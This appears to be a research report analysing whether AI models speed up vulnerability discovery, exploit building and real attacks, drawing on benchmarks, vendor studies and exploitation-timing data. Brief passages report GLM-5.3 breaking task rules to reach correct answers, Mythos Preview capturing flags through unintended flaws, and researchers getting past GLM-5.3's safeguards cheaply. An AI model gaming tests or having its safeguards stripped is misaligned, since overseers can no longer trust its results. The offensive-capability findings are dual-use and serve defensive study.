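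Firefox users had even less chance to update in time, because Mozilla publishes fixes in its source code before it releases the new version of the browser. For these flaws the median gap was 19 days, so an attacker could have had an exploit before users had anything to install. However, the researchers gave the models patches that the researchers already knew were security fixes, while an attacker would first have to pick these out from the ordinary changes to Mozilla's code.

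The study also casts some doubt on ranking patches by risk. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one rated "unlikely". If the ratings reflect what human attackers find worthwhile, an owner who relies on them may delay patches for flaws that AI can exploit.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person with no special expertise can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon, which goes a little beyond their results. Mythos Preview built exploits for only eight of the 21 Windows flaws, and it worked in a set-up that experts had prepared. Still, eight exploits are more than enough for an attacker.

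A bigger limitation in applying these results to old infrastructure is that neither test involved breaking into a router or firewall from the internet. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine. The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine on its own, and an attacker would have to get past further barriers in the complete browser. An unsupported device also gets no new patches of its own for attackers to study.

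### The clearest gain is in building exploits

Opus 4.8 came close to Mythos Preview at causing crashes but was far behind at building exploits. Other tests show much the same pattern.

In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Riverside, tested whether an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, could trigger crashes from known flaws in the Linux kernel. They gave it patches for 100 flaws that people had previously exploited. In a single run, the model reproduced 56 of them, at an average of $4 and 19 minutes per flaw, including those it failed to reproduce. Repeated runs raised the total to 64. The researchers did not ask the model to build exploits.

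The models differ much more at building exploits than at finding flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, an academic test with 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Every model could trigger flaws. Mythos Preview took full control of the engine through 21 of them, and no other model did so with the same tools. On ExploitGym, a broader test with 898 flaws and a two-hour limit for each, Mythos Preview succeeded through the intended flaw 157 times and the older Claude Opus 4.6 did so 15 times. The testers switched off some security defences for that comparison, so the success rate against well-protected software would probably be lower.

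The gain in finding flaws is harder to judge. ExploitBench and ExploitGym don't measure it, because both start from a known flaw. Mozilla reported 271 Firefox flaws found with one Claude model, compared with 22 found with the previous one. That suggests a large improvement, but the counts also depend on how long and how widely each model searched.

AI was already good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview. According to Lbath and colleagues, the first agents that could find and confirm real flaws without human help appeared in mid-2025. That August, one such system searched Android apps for unknown flaws, and 97% of the flaws it reported were real.

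In the earlier firewall calculation, faster discovery of flaws harmed unsupported equipment far more than faster exploit building did. Mythos Preview's clearest advance is in building exploits, so it matters more for supported equipment. The danger to unsupported equipment depends more on how well AI finds new flaws, and attackers may not need a restricted model to find them.

### Ninety hours on embedded software

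In November 2026 Forescout, which sells tools for monitoring and isolating connected devices, published the closest thing so far to a test on legacy equipment. Its researchers used generally available Claude models to examine 10 TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets a device communicate over a network. Manufacturers build these stacks into industrial controllers, medical devices and network equipment, and the same stack can be in products from many companies.

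Geller (2026) reports in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* that a research team using AI confirmed 99 flaws in 90 hours, work the team estimated would have taken nine months without AI. Sixty-six of the flaws were previously unreported, and the researchers rated just over half of those as high or critical in severity.

*AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch them* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the system worked. Ordinary code scanners first flagged suspicious patterns, such as copying more data than a block of memory can hold. They used 32 rules that the team had developed using records from its earlier investigations. AI agents then judged whether an attacker could reach and exploit the suspect code. Finally, the system tried to run the software and trigger the flaw, and the researchers could step in to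 guide it. This produced 362 findings, or 312 without duplicates, of which 99 were confirmed.

The AI models were cheap to use. Automated inspection cost $935, and adding the estimated cost of tests that ran the software brings the total for AI models to between $1,200 and $2,300. *AI cuts networking flaw hunting to 90 hours* (Sugue, 2026) gives an average of $2.58 per finding, but that is the $935 divided by all 362 initial findings, most of which were duplicates or false alarms. Dividing the total by the 99 confirmed flaws gives $12 to $23 each.

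The cost of the models excludes labor. Validation took about 80 of the 90 hours. If researchers paid $100 an hour had done all of it, it would have cost about $8,000, several times as much as the models. The 90 hours also exclude the work of building the system. Daniel dos Santos, Forescout's vice president of research, said AI "did not eliminate the need for expert vulnerability researchers".

The comparison with nine months is rough too. That figure comes from Project Memoria, a 2020–2021 investigation of 14 stacks, seven of which were among the 10 in the new study. Nine months of full-time work by one person is about 1,560 hours, which would make the new method about 17 times as fast. If several people worked on the manual analysis, the gain was larger.

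The system found only 40% of the known flaws in these stacks, so a defender could not rely on it to show that a product is safe. If it caught unknown flaws at the same rate, the 66 new ones it found would be 40% of about 165, leaving roughly 100 still unreported. This is only a guess, because the scanning rules drew on past cases and may have worked better on familiar kinds of flaw, in which case even more would remain.

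Keeping source code secret gives some protection, but not much. Sugue reports that analysing compiled software cost about six times as much as analysing source code and took twice as long. If that cost ratio held for the whole process, finding and confirming a flaw in closed software would cost roughly $70 to $140 in model fees. That is worryingly little for obscure devices that were safe because nobody had bothered to examine them.

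Forescout reported 54 of the new flaws to vendors and maintainers. Siemens has identified affected building controllers in its APOGEE, Desigo and TALON product lines, and other vendors are still investigating. A fix has to pass from the stack's developer through the makers of firmware and finished products before it reaches owners, and owners of discontinued products may never receive one.

Forescout advised owners to isolate unsupported devices in tightly controlled parts of the network, but did not conclude that the devices must be removed. Its chief executive, Barry Mainz, said that containing risk should take priority over patching. Forescout also sells containment products. Still, its study provides the best evidence that AI can find flaws in old embedded software, and the company considered isolation a workable response.

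A newer internal research model has since helped Anthropic find a flaw in even more widespread software. The company's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026), published on 30 November, describes the flaw, which is in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. Anthropic helped to patch it but warned that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. Servers whose makers have stopped issuing firmware updates will probably never get the fix.

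### How soon everyone has the same tools

In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would become widely available within 6 to 12 months. The first arrived about three months later, in August, when the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) released GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. Vonk (2026) reports the raw counts as 50 and 56 in *Open weights, no brakes*. A difference that small could easily be chance. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.3's predecessor scored zero.

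These rates look low compared with the ExploitBench result in May, when Mythos Preview exploited 21 of 41 flaws. Much of the difference arises because these rates are per attempt, whereas in May a flaw counted as exploited if one of several tries succeeded. Attackers can also retry, at least while they are building an exploit on their own machines.

In another test, a researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. According to Vonk, the model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

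Zhipu's safeguards do little to prevent misuse. Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. Vonk estimates that removing Zhipu's safeguards costs about $1,200. Anthropic sells closed models and so has an interest in stressing the dangers of an open competitor, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged Zhipu's GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

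GLM-5.3 seems to be good at finding flaws too. Zhipu reported that the model found 2,436 in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Lbath and colleagues cite an October 2026 test of another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in which 94.5% of the flaws it reported in a company's production code were real.

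Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones differ, partly because they measure the gap differently. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the US frontier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap of six to seven months, estimated by the research institute Epoch AI, which compared the model's score on a combined index with those of earlier closed models. Lbath and colleagues found an average delay of about eight months across twelve security benchmarks over several years.

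Benchmark scores can mislead, though. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 succeeded in some multistage attacks but broke the rules on other tasks to get the right answer (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Testers have to check how a model succeeded. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview captured 226 secret codes that marked a break-in, but the graders accepted only the 157 it had captured using the intended flaw.

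A delay of four to eight months helps a vendor, which can use a restricted model to find and fix flaws before attackers have a similar one. It helps owners of unsupported equipment much less. If an owner plans to keep an old router for another four years, even an eight-month delay covers only a sixth of that time, and nobody will write patches for the router during the delay.

### From a test to a real attack

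Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that, besides building an exploit, attackers have to find vulnerable machines, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Finding the machines and delivering the exploit are fairly easy with edge devices, which face the internet. For equipment inside a network, reaching the target may be the hardest part.

An exploit that works on one device may also fail on a slightly different one. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how Forescout researchers used Claude to adapt an exploit from one WAGO industrial controller to another model. The work took hours and eventually left the controller unusable. That would be a failure for a spy who wants to stay hidden in a network, but it may be enough for an attacker who wants to stop a pump. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones,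 2026) reports that Claude could help attackers develop strategies against the kinds of industrial controllers that water utilities use.

Other results suggest that reliability is improving, at least against a single known target. In the Firefox test, Mythos Preview crashed the engine on all 50 tries for seven of the 18 flaws, while Opus 4.8 did so for only one. Cheng and colleagues also describe a V8 flaw for which the public exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time, using a method that a human expert had rejected as too complicated. Reliability matters because an attacker may get only one chance before a failed attempt gives them away.

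Closed firmware is harder to test on than Windows. Microsoft publishes files that name many of the functions in its compiled code, and the models in the n-day study had them, but makers of routers and controllers usually don't provide anything similar. This difficulty can evidently be overcome. The security company Claroty asked an AI agent to reproduce three flaws in Danfoss refrigeration controllers, and *Firmware to Root in 30 Minutes* (Zaltzman, 2026) gives half an hour as the time it took to get root, meaning full control of the device. Claroty's researchers had already found the flaws, so the agent had the easier job of recreating an attack they knew was possible.

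In most of these tests, the models worked in containers and virtual machines with no security team to notice a hundred failed attempts or cut off a suspicious connection. In a well-run network, defenders have a chance to catch an intruder after the exploit succeeds, which may be one reason attacks outside the laboratory have not clearly sped up. That chance is smaller on a router, where monitoring is usually weaker.

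## Whether real attacks now arrive sooner

The dates of first attacks are the best evidence on whether attackers outside the laboratory have become faster, but the published figures seem to contradict each other. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates that the average first attack came 63 days after the patch in 2018 and seven days before it in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median attack in VulnCheck's data came sooner in early 2026 than in 2025, but that a smaller share of attacks came by the day of disclosure. Lbath and colleagues used CISA's catalogue and found no noticeable change since 2022.

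These figures can all be right because they measure different intervals. Suppose the vendor of the firewall with the login flaw releases a patch on 1 April and attackers first use the flaw on 5 April. The CVE record appears on 8 April, and CISA adds the flaw to its KEV catalogue on 15 April. Mandiant measures from the patch to the first known attack, which gives 4 days. VulnCheck measures from CVE publication to the earliest evidence of an attack, which gives −3 days. Lbath and colleagues measure from CVE publication to CISA's listing, which gives 7 days.

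The samples differ too. For 2023, Mandiant analysed 138 flaws that became public that year and that attackers were known to have used, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. VulnCheck counts flaws of any age if the first evidence of an attack appeared in the period. It found 884 in 2025, according to Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), and 495 in the first half of 2026. Lbath and colleagues count only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of the CVE record.

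| Source and statistic | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, mean | patch release | first known attack | 63 days (2018–19), 32 (2021–22), 5 (2023), −1 (2024), about −7 (2025) |
| VulnCheck, share attacked by the day of publication | CVE publication | earliest evidence of an attack | 23.6% (2024), 29.0% (2025), 23.4% (first half of 2026) |
| VulnCheck, median | CVE publication | earliest evidence of an attack | 120 days (2025), 80 days (first half of 2026) |
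| Lbath and colleagues, median | CVE record | CISA listing | 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 |
| Lbath and colleagues, share listed by the day of the record | CVE record | CISA listing | 24% to 30% a year, with no trend |

### What a negative average means

Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, interprets the mean of −7 days as evidence that attackers "routinely" exploit flaws before a patch exists. Attackers do often use zero-days, but a negative mean doesn't measure how often, because a few very early attacks can outweigh many later ones.

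Suppose attackers exploit three flaws 60 days before the patch and seven flaws 10 days after it. The mean time from patch to exploitation is (3 × −60 + 7 × 10) ÷ 10 = −11 days, but the median is 10 days. An owner who installs every patch within a week fixes seven of the ten flaws before attackers exploit them.

The mean also doesn't show which flaws are being exploited sooner, and it can fall further when the change matters far less to someone deciding how fast to patch. If attackers start using the three zero-days 100 days before the patch instead of 60, the mean falls to −23 and the median stays at 10, but an owner who patches weekly is no worse off on the other seven flaws. If AI lets attackers exploit those seven flaws one day after the patch instead of 10, the mean falls to −17.3, the median falls to 1, and weekly patching is too slow for all ten.

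The sign of the mean is of little use to an owner, because attackers were already exploiting most of the flaws Mandiant tracks before a patch existed when the mean turned negative in 2024. In 2023, they did so for 97 of 138 flaws, so the median first attack came before the patch, although the mean was five days after it. Zero-days had already made up 61% to 62% of the total in the years just before 2023, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* (2024).

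The estimate for 2025 may also rise. If it covers flaws disclosed in 2025, as the earlier analysis did for 2023, it leaves out any that attackers first exploit later. Suppose 100 flaws have a mean of −7 days, and attackers later exploit five more, each 200 days after its patch. The mean for all 105 would be about +3 days.

Patching is still useful when the mean is negative, because the mean measures time only to the first attack, and other attackers often follow. Mandiant found at least two groups using a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software before the patch and three more using it afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). An owner who escaped the earlier groups could still keep out the other three by patching at once.

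### Most of the fall came before AI

Mandiant's mean time to exploit fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop came by 2023. Lbath and colleagues date the first AI agents that could find zero-days in real software to 2024, so AI can explain at most a small part of the drop.

Attackers do seem to have become faster without it. They used 12% of the n-days in the 2023 sample within a day of the patch's release, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, according to CPO Magazine. Only two of the 41 took longer than six months, compared with at least a quarter in earlier years. An owner who patched within a week in 2023 would still have done so before the first known attack on about 71% of the n-days.

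Some of the fall may come from investigators noticing more zero-day attacks, which adds negative numbers to the average even if attackers haven't changed. The dates are also rough, because victims and vendors often give only the month or quarter of a first attack, or no date at all. Mandiant considered its 2023 figures conservative, and CPO Magazine reports that Mandiant also had specific evidence of attackers deliberately moving faster to beat patching cycles.

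Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 zero-days used in attacks in 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 a year that it had seen over the previous five years. If AI had given attackers many new zero-days by then, the number should have risen sharply. But the count includes only zero-days that somebody detected and disclosed, so it could miss a rise in attacks that nobody noticed.

### Why VulnCheck's median fell

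In VulnCheck's data, the median time to an attack fell by a third, from 120 days to 80, even though the share of flaws attacked by the day of publication also fell. The table shows the full distribution, which explains how both could happen. It combines the counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) and converts them to shares.

| First evidence of an attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
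|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of CVE publication | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
| 1–31 days after | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
| 32–365 days after | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
| 1–2 years after | 92 (10.4%) | 56 (11.3%) |
| 2–4 years after | 117 (13.2%) | 37 (7.5%) |
| More than 4 years after | 111 (12.6%) | 55 (11.1%) |

The share attacked within about a month of publication (the first two rows combined) barely changed, from 38.0% in 2025 to 38.6% in early 2026. The median fell because attacks on flaws more than two years old made up a smaller share of the total, and attacks one month to one year after publication made up a larger one. If researchers reported fewer new attacks on old flaws, the median would fall even if no one attacked new flaws sooner.

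The best hint of a real speed-up is in the row for 1–31 days, where faster exploits built from patches should show up. VulnCheck found 75 flaws in this group in half a year, almost as many as in all of 2025. But the share of flaws attacked by the day of publication fell by nearly as much as the 1–31 day share rose. Earlier publication of CVE records could produce both changes. An attack on 3 March counts as before publication if the record appears on 5 March, but falls in the 1–31 day row if it appears on 1 March.

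VulnCheck may have contributed to the drop in the first row, because it also issues CVE numbers. It published the records for 81 of the 884 flaws in 2025 and 34 of the 495 in early 2026. If attackers were already using most of the flaws it published, VulnCheck's publishing alone would account for about two of the drop's 5.5 percentage points.

The mix of products and sources changed as well. Network edge devices were the most common targets in 2025, while content management systems, the software behind many websites, made up a third of the total in early 2026. Many of those flaws were in WordPress plugins. CrowdSec, a new source for VulnCheck in 2025, was the first to report 64 of the 495 flaws in early 2026. A comparison between years is therefore partly a comparison of different products and different sources.

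Grouping flaws by their publication date avoids some of these problems. Garrity found that attackers used roughly 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. The number of CVE records had grown by 45% over the previous six months, while the number of flaws newly known to be under attack had grown by only 10%. Early attacks have therefore not kept pace with the number of new flaws, although attackers will probably use more of the flaws published in 2026 later.

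### Speed-ups that come from record-keeping

The website Zero Day Clock shows a much more dramatic trend, with the average time to exploit falling from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.6 days in 2026, and its makers predict one minute in 2028. jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026), a critique by someone who works on the vulnerability database VulnDB, argues that the site's chart mostly reflects skewed data. VulnDB competes with VulnCheck, one of the chart's sources, but the objections are easy to check.

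The site defines the interval in two ways. One runs from the CVE's disclosure to a confirmed attack, and the other from public disclosure to the availability of an exploit. A working exploit can go unused for months or forever.

Second, almost nobody kept lists of exploited flaws in 2018, and VulnCheck didn't exist until 2021. If attackers used a new flaw in 2018 but the earliest attack in a catalogue is from 2021, the flaw appears to have gone unused for three years. For recent flaws, a chart can only show short delays because later attacks haven't happened yet. A chart made in March 2026 can't show a delay of more than a few months for a flaw published that January. Both errors make attackers appear to speed up.

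Third, a CVE record doesn't show when a flaw became public. jericho.blog cites a flaw in the Sendmail email program that became public in 1983 and has a CVE number from 1999. If a flaw becomes public in January, attackers use it in February, and its CVE record appears in March, then a clock based on CVE dates counts it as a zero-day. This may be why Zero Day Clock counts 320 zero-days for 2024 while VulnDB counts 89. The same problem affects VulnCheck's free data and the study by Lbath and colleagues, but it creates a false trend only if the usual delay in publishing records grows or shrinks.

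The choice of which flaws to count can affect the result just as much. Qualys, which sells software for finding and fixing flaws, found in *The Broken Physics of Remediation* that attackers had exploits for half of 52 high-profile flaws before disclosure. That is about twice the share of flaws that VulnCheck found had been attacked by the day of publication. Flaws often become high-profile because attackers used them before a patch existed, so a sample of high-profile flaws will include many early attacks.

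### The November 2026 study

Lbath and colleagues, at NIST and universities in France and the United States, made the broadest comparison of predictions with records. They collected 503 statements about AI's effects on vulnerability research from AI companies, software vendors, maintainers, government agencies and researchers. They derived seven expected consequences from these statements, including more disclosures and faster attacks, and checked each against about a decade of public data. Their main source was the public CVE list as of 31 October 2026, which held 304,028 records published since 2018.

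The list gained 89,749 disclosure records from January to October 2026, 2.3 times the 39,638 it gained in the same months of 2025. The monthly count almost quadrupled during 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. The share of records rated high or critical in severity was 46% in 2025 and rose to 56% between July and October 2026.

It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. An AI system was listed as the finder in 268 records in 2025 and in 2,290 between January and October 2026, which is still under 3% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because most records don't include the tool used. The timing fits AI as a cause, as does the rise in first-time finders, who received 70% of the credits in 2026, up from 51% in 2025. If AI helps first-time finders discover flaws, it can probably help inexperienced attackers too.

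Attacks did not speed up in the same way. The median time from a CVE record to CISA's listing stayed between two and five days each year from 2022 to 2026. Lbath and colleagues also timed the first public exploit code, using two exploit collections and code published on GitHub. The median exploit appeared one to two days after the record from 2020 to 2025, and five days after it in 2026. These figures may miss exploits that attackers build for themselves, since they have no reason to publish them.

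The study handles recent flaws more carefully than Zero Day Clock. For the timing of attacks and exploit code, it includes only records with at least 104 days of follow-up, so the 2026 figures stop at records from mid-July. The 90-day limit on CISA listings then gives old and new flaws the same time to qualify. But because of that limit, the study can't detect a change in attacks that come after 90 days. If attackers began using a group of flaws after 100 days instead of 300, none of those flaws would enter the sample.

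CISA's dates also make fast changes hard to see. CISA lists a flaw only after it has reliable evidence, and it publishes the listing date rather than the day attackers first used the flaw. If CISA takes four days to get that evidence, a flaw attacked within an hour of disclosure and another attacked three days later could both appear on about the same date. A median of two to five days has little room to fall further, and AI's ability to build exploits within hours would matter in this range.

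This study is therefore good evidence against a large general speed-up before the summer of 2026, but weak evidence against a change from days to hours.

### How attackers have used AI

Confirmed cases show that some attackers use AI, but most of the detailed examples have little to do with turning patches into exploits. Kutscher describes two kinds of malware, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, that query language models while running in order to avoid detection. A third, QUIETVAULT, steals login credentials and looks for AI command-line tools on the infected computer, using any it finds to search for configuration files. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) adds that attackers use AI to study targets, deceive people and write malware.

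Kutscher did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". Most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. Attackers got in through exploits in 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated, and through voice phishing, in which they talk a victim into giving access, in 11%. Attackers who can get a new password by phoning a help desk may see little need to build an exploit, even with AI.

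Lbath and colleagues cite three reports of attackers using AI more directly. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had disrupted a spying campaign that used AI to run its operations. In May 2026 Google reported that attackers were using AI to exploit vulnerabilities, and in September the security company Gambit Security described autonomous agents breaking into hundreds of online retailers for $25 a target. No source has yet attributed a measurable share of intrusions to such agents.

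The Gambit case suggests that AI might increase the number of victims before it affects the date of the first attack. At $25 each, attacking 1,000 shops would cost $25,000. None of the timing measures would show an increase in victims, because they all stop at the first attack.

Attackers have also become faster after the break-in. In many cases, one group breaks in and then passes the access to another, such as a ransomware gang. The median time between the break-in and this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant attributes the drop to the first group increasingly working directly with the second, often installing the second group's malware during the break-in instead of selling the access later. A large speed-up in attacks is therefore not, by itself, evidence that attackers are using AI.

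VulnCheck examined 1,061 flaws that AI had helped people find. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all flaws in early 2026. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings by its models, of which 126 had become published CVE records and one was known to be under attack. Garrity concludes that the evidence so far makes AI discovery look "overhyped", though he also calls its impact "real but modest". These figures cover only flaws that researchers found and reported, so they exclude any that attackers found with AI and kept to themselves.

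### Why the records lag behind the laboratory

One explanation is that attackers have not yet adopted AI on a large scale, and they may have little reason to hurry. Many flaws disclosed in 2023 had a public proof of concept or exploit, but 72% of those had no known attacks. Mandiant also found no consistent link between the release of an exploit and the timing of attacks, according to Help Net Security. If attackers ignore most free exploits, cheaper exploits alone may not change their behaviour much.

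Difficulty does delay attacks on some valuable targets, though. In 2023 attackers quickly used a simple flaw in a WordPress payment plugin once an exploit was available. They took much longer to use a flaw in the VPN software on Fortinet firewalls, although exploits were public, because a reliable attack had to get past several memory protections. AI could shorten such delays, since its clearest recent gains are in building difficult exploits. Any speed-up may therefore appear first in flaws that are hard to exploit on valuable equipment, including firewalls, and have little effect on an average dominated by easier flaws.

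Another possibility is that defenders are finding and patching more flaws before attackers can use them as zero-days. The number of vulnerability records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times in 2026, after never rising more than 1.3 times in any year from 2019 to 2025. Records from outside researchers and bug bounty programmes rose only 1.6 times. Lbath and colleagues infer that the owners of code have gained the most from AI discovery so far.

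This would help explain why the number of flaws under attack has grown so slowly. It explains less convincingly why the timing has not changed, because attackers can study every extra patch. If attackers were widely using AI to build exploits from patches, the first attacks on unpatched machines should come sooner, however many flaws vendors had fixed.

The catalogues may also be missing attacks. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of its 495 newly exploited flaws against vulnerable machines it had set up as decoys. CISA's catalogue included only 12 of those 61. The gap may partly reflect CISA's focus on flaws that matter to federal agencies, but it still leaves the study by Lbath and colleagues with a narrow view of attacks. In March 2026, VulnDB listed 6,810 flaws with known attacks, VulnCheck 4,621 and CISA 1,536. More than 800 of those in VulnDB had no CVE number.

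Missing attacks would hide a trend toward earlier attacks only if fast attacks were more likely to go unrecorded or the unrecorded share had grown. That is plausible for attacks by careful spies. Intruders using the BRICKSTORM backdoor, often on equipment that can't run ordinary security software, went undetected for an average of 393 days. If someone used AI to build an exploit in July 2026 and stayed hidden that long, the attack might not appear in any catalogue until August 2027.

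The simplest explanation may be that the data end too soon. Mandiant's 2025 figures predate Mythos Preview, and VulnCheck's stop in June 2026. The attack timings of Lbath and colleagues cover flaws published by mid-July, before GLM-5.3 in August gave anyone who could download it abilities similar to Mythos Preview's. All three data sets therefore cover a period when most attackers lacked access to models as capable as the best in the laboratory tests. On this evidence, AI had probably not sped up most attacks by the middle of 2026, but we can infer very little about the months since.

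### Timing for edge devices

Edge devices matter most for removal orders, but little data covers them separately. Mandiant lists them among the systems that attackers increasingly exploit before vendors release a patch, but it doesn't report a separate average for them. In one case, a group it calls UNC5221 used two zero-days in the same VPN product within three months. Faster patching would not have stopped the first attacks in that campaign.

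Of the ten product categories VulnCheck charts, the four that attackers seemed to exploit fastest in the first half of 2026 were security tools, developer tools, device management platforms and desktop applications. Attackers continued to target network edge devices heavily, but those devices were not among the fastest four. The data shows no sign that AI has made attacks on edge devices arrive especially early, though the small numbers in each category could hide a change.

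Mandiant's series is even less informative about unsupported equipment. Its definition of a zero-day excludes end-of-life technologies, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum. A flaw that never gets a patch can't be an n-day either, so attackers could exploit an abandoned router for years without affecting the average time-to-exploit of −7 days.

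VulnCheck measures from CVE publication instead, so it can include flaws that have no patch. In the first half of 2026, it found the first evidence of attacks on 55 flaws that had been public for more than four years. Where a patch existed, only devices that had never received it were still vulnerable.

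## Whether fixes are made and installed in time

The claim that reactive patching is collapsing covers both the time a vendor takes to make a fix and the time an owner takes to install it. When attackers succeed with a flaw that the vendor patched four years ago, the problem is the owner's delay. While the vendor is working on a fix, the flaw is usually secret, so the delay does harm only if somebody else finds the flaw or the secret leaks. After the release, attackers can study the patch to learn about the flaw.

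### How long vendors take

The Zero Day Initiative, a programme run by the security company Trend Micro, passes researchers' findings to vendors and gives them 120 days to release a fix. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but that quarter covers only six weeks and 28 fixed cases, so a few slow vendors could account for the rise.

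The steady median is weaker evidence than it seems, because vendors may time their fixes to the deadline and the figure covers only flaws that they fixed. Suppose a vendor used to receive ten reports a month and fixed each in 100 days. If the reports double and it still fixes only ten a month, the median can stay at 100 days while the backlog grows by ten a month. The sampled advisories also can't show how vendors handle flaws that AI finds, because none of them credits an AI system.

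From 2020 to 2023, Chrome's developers took a median of 50 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders. The median was 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. When a report named an AI system as the finder, they took 16 to 26 days. Google can afford a large security team, so these times are probably close to the best case.

Even if vendors fix flaws as quickly as before, the wait may have become more dangerous for their customers, because AI makes it harder to keep a flaw secret. If other people rediscover 5.7% of secret flaws in a year, as the older estimate suggests, the chance of rediscovery during a 110-day wait is just under 2%. If AI made rediscovery ten times as frequent, the chance would be about 16%, though the tenfold increase is only an assumption.

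### Reports that pile up

Some flaws never get a fix. Lbath and colleagues compared programmes that notify code maintainers of flaws, and found large differences in how many reports led to a fix.

| Source of the reports | How they reach the maintainers | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, an automated testing service for open-source software | through the project's own workflow | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
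| Project Zero, Google's team of flaw hunters | curated | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | curated | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, an AI system | curated | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot, an automated tester for the Linux kernel | in bulk | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme | in bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | in bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
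| Anthropic, sent directly | in bulk | 3,216 | 5% |
| XBOW, an AI system for finding flaws | in bulk | 1,060 | 12% |

The four sets of bulk reports from AI programmes contain 8,265 reports. Maintainers had fixed 1,265 of them, leaving 7,000 without a fix. Some of these may be false alarms or very recent, so the number of real, neglected flaws is probably smaller.

Fixes were already slow before AI accelerated the discovery of flaws. Between 2019 and 2023, kernel developers fixed only about a quarter of syzbot's reports within 90 days. AI now lets many more organisations send reports on that scale. Checking reports better before sending them may help, since maintainers fixed 25% of the Anthropic reports that a firm had reviewed and only 5% of those sent directly. But Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes differ in their targets and in the age and severity of the flaws, so the method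 of sending can't explain the whole gap.

A low share is also less worrying if maintainers fix the worst flaws first, but the totals don't show whether they do. Still, the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, says in *Security Stagflation* that backlogs led to the closure of two programmes that paid people for reporting flaws. One belonged to curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, and the other was HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty.

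Companies that search their own code do much better at getting flaws fixed. Mozilla, Google's Chrome team and Microsoft have each shipped many times more fixes than before, and they don't have to persuade an outsider to write them. When an open-source project leaves a flaw unfixed, equipment makers that build its code into their products have to write the patch themselves or wait, even for routers they still support.

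### How much owners install

Owners are doing worse than the big vendors. According to CyberScoop, Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations handled the flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. In 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

According to the password-management company Passwork, even the top performers in Verizon's data patch at most 30–40% of known exploited flaws within a week, and that maximum has barely changed in three years. If AI can turn a patch into an exploit within hours, most of these flaws will still be open when the exploit is ready, even in well-run organisations.

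These numbers slightly understate progress because partial patching doesn't count as a full fix. A company that has patched 990 of its 1,000 affected laptops is much safer than one that has patched none, although an intruder may need only one of the remaining ten.

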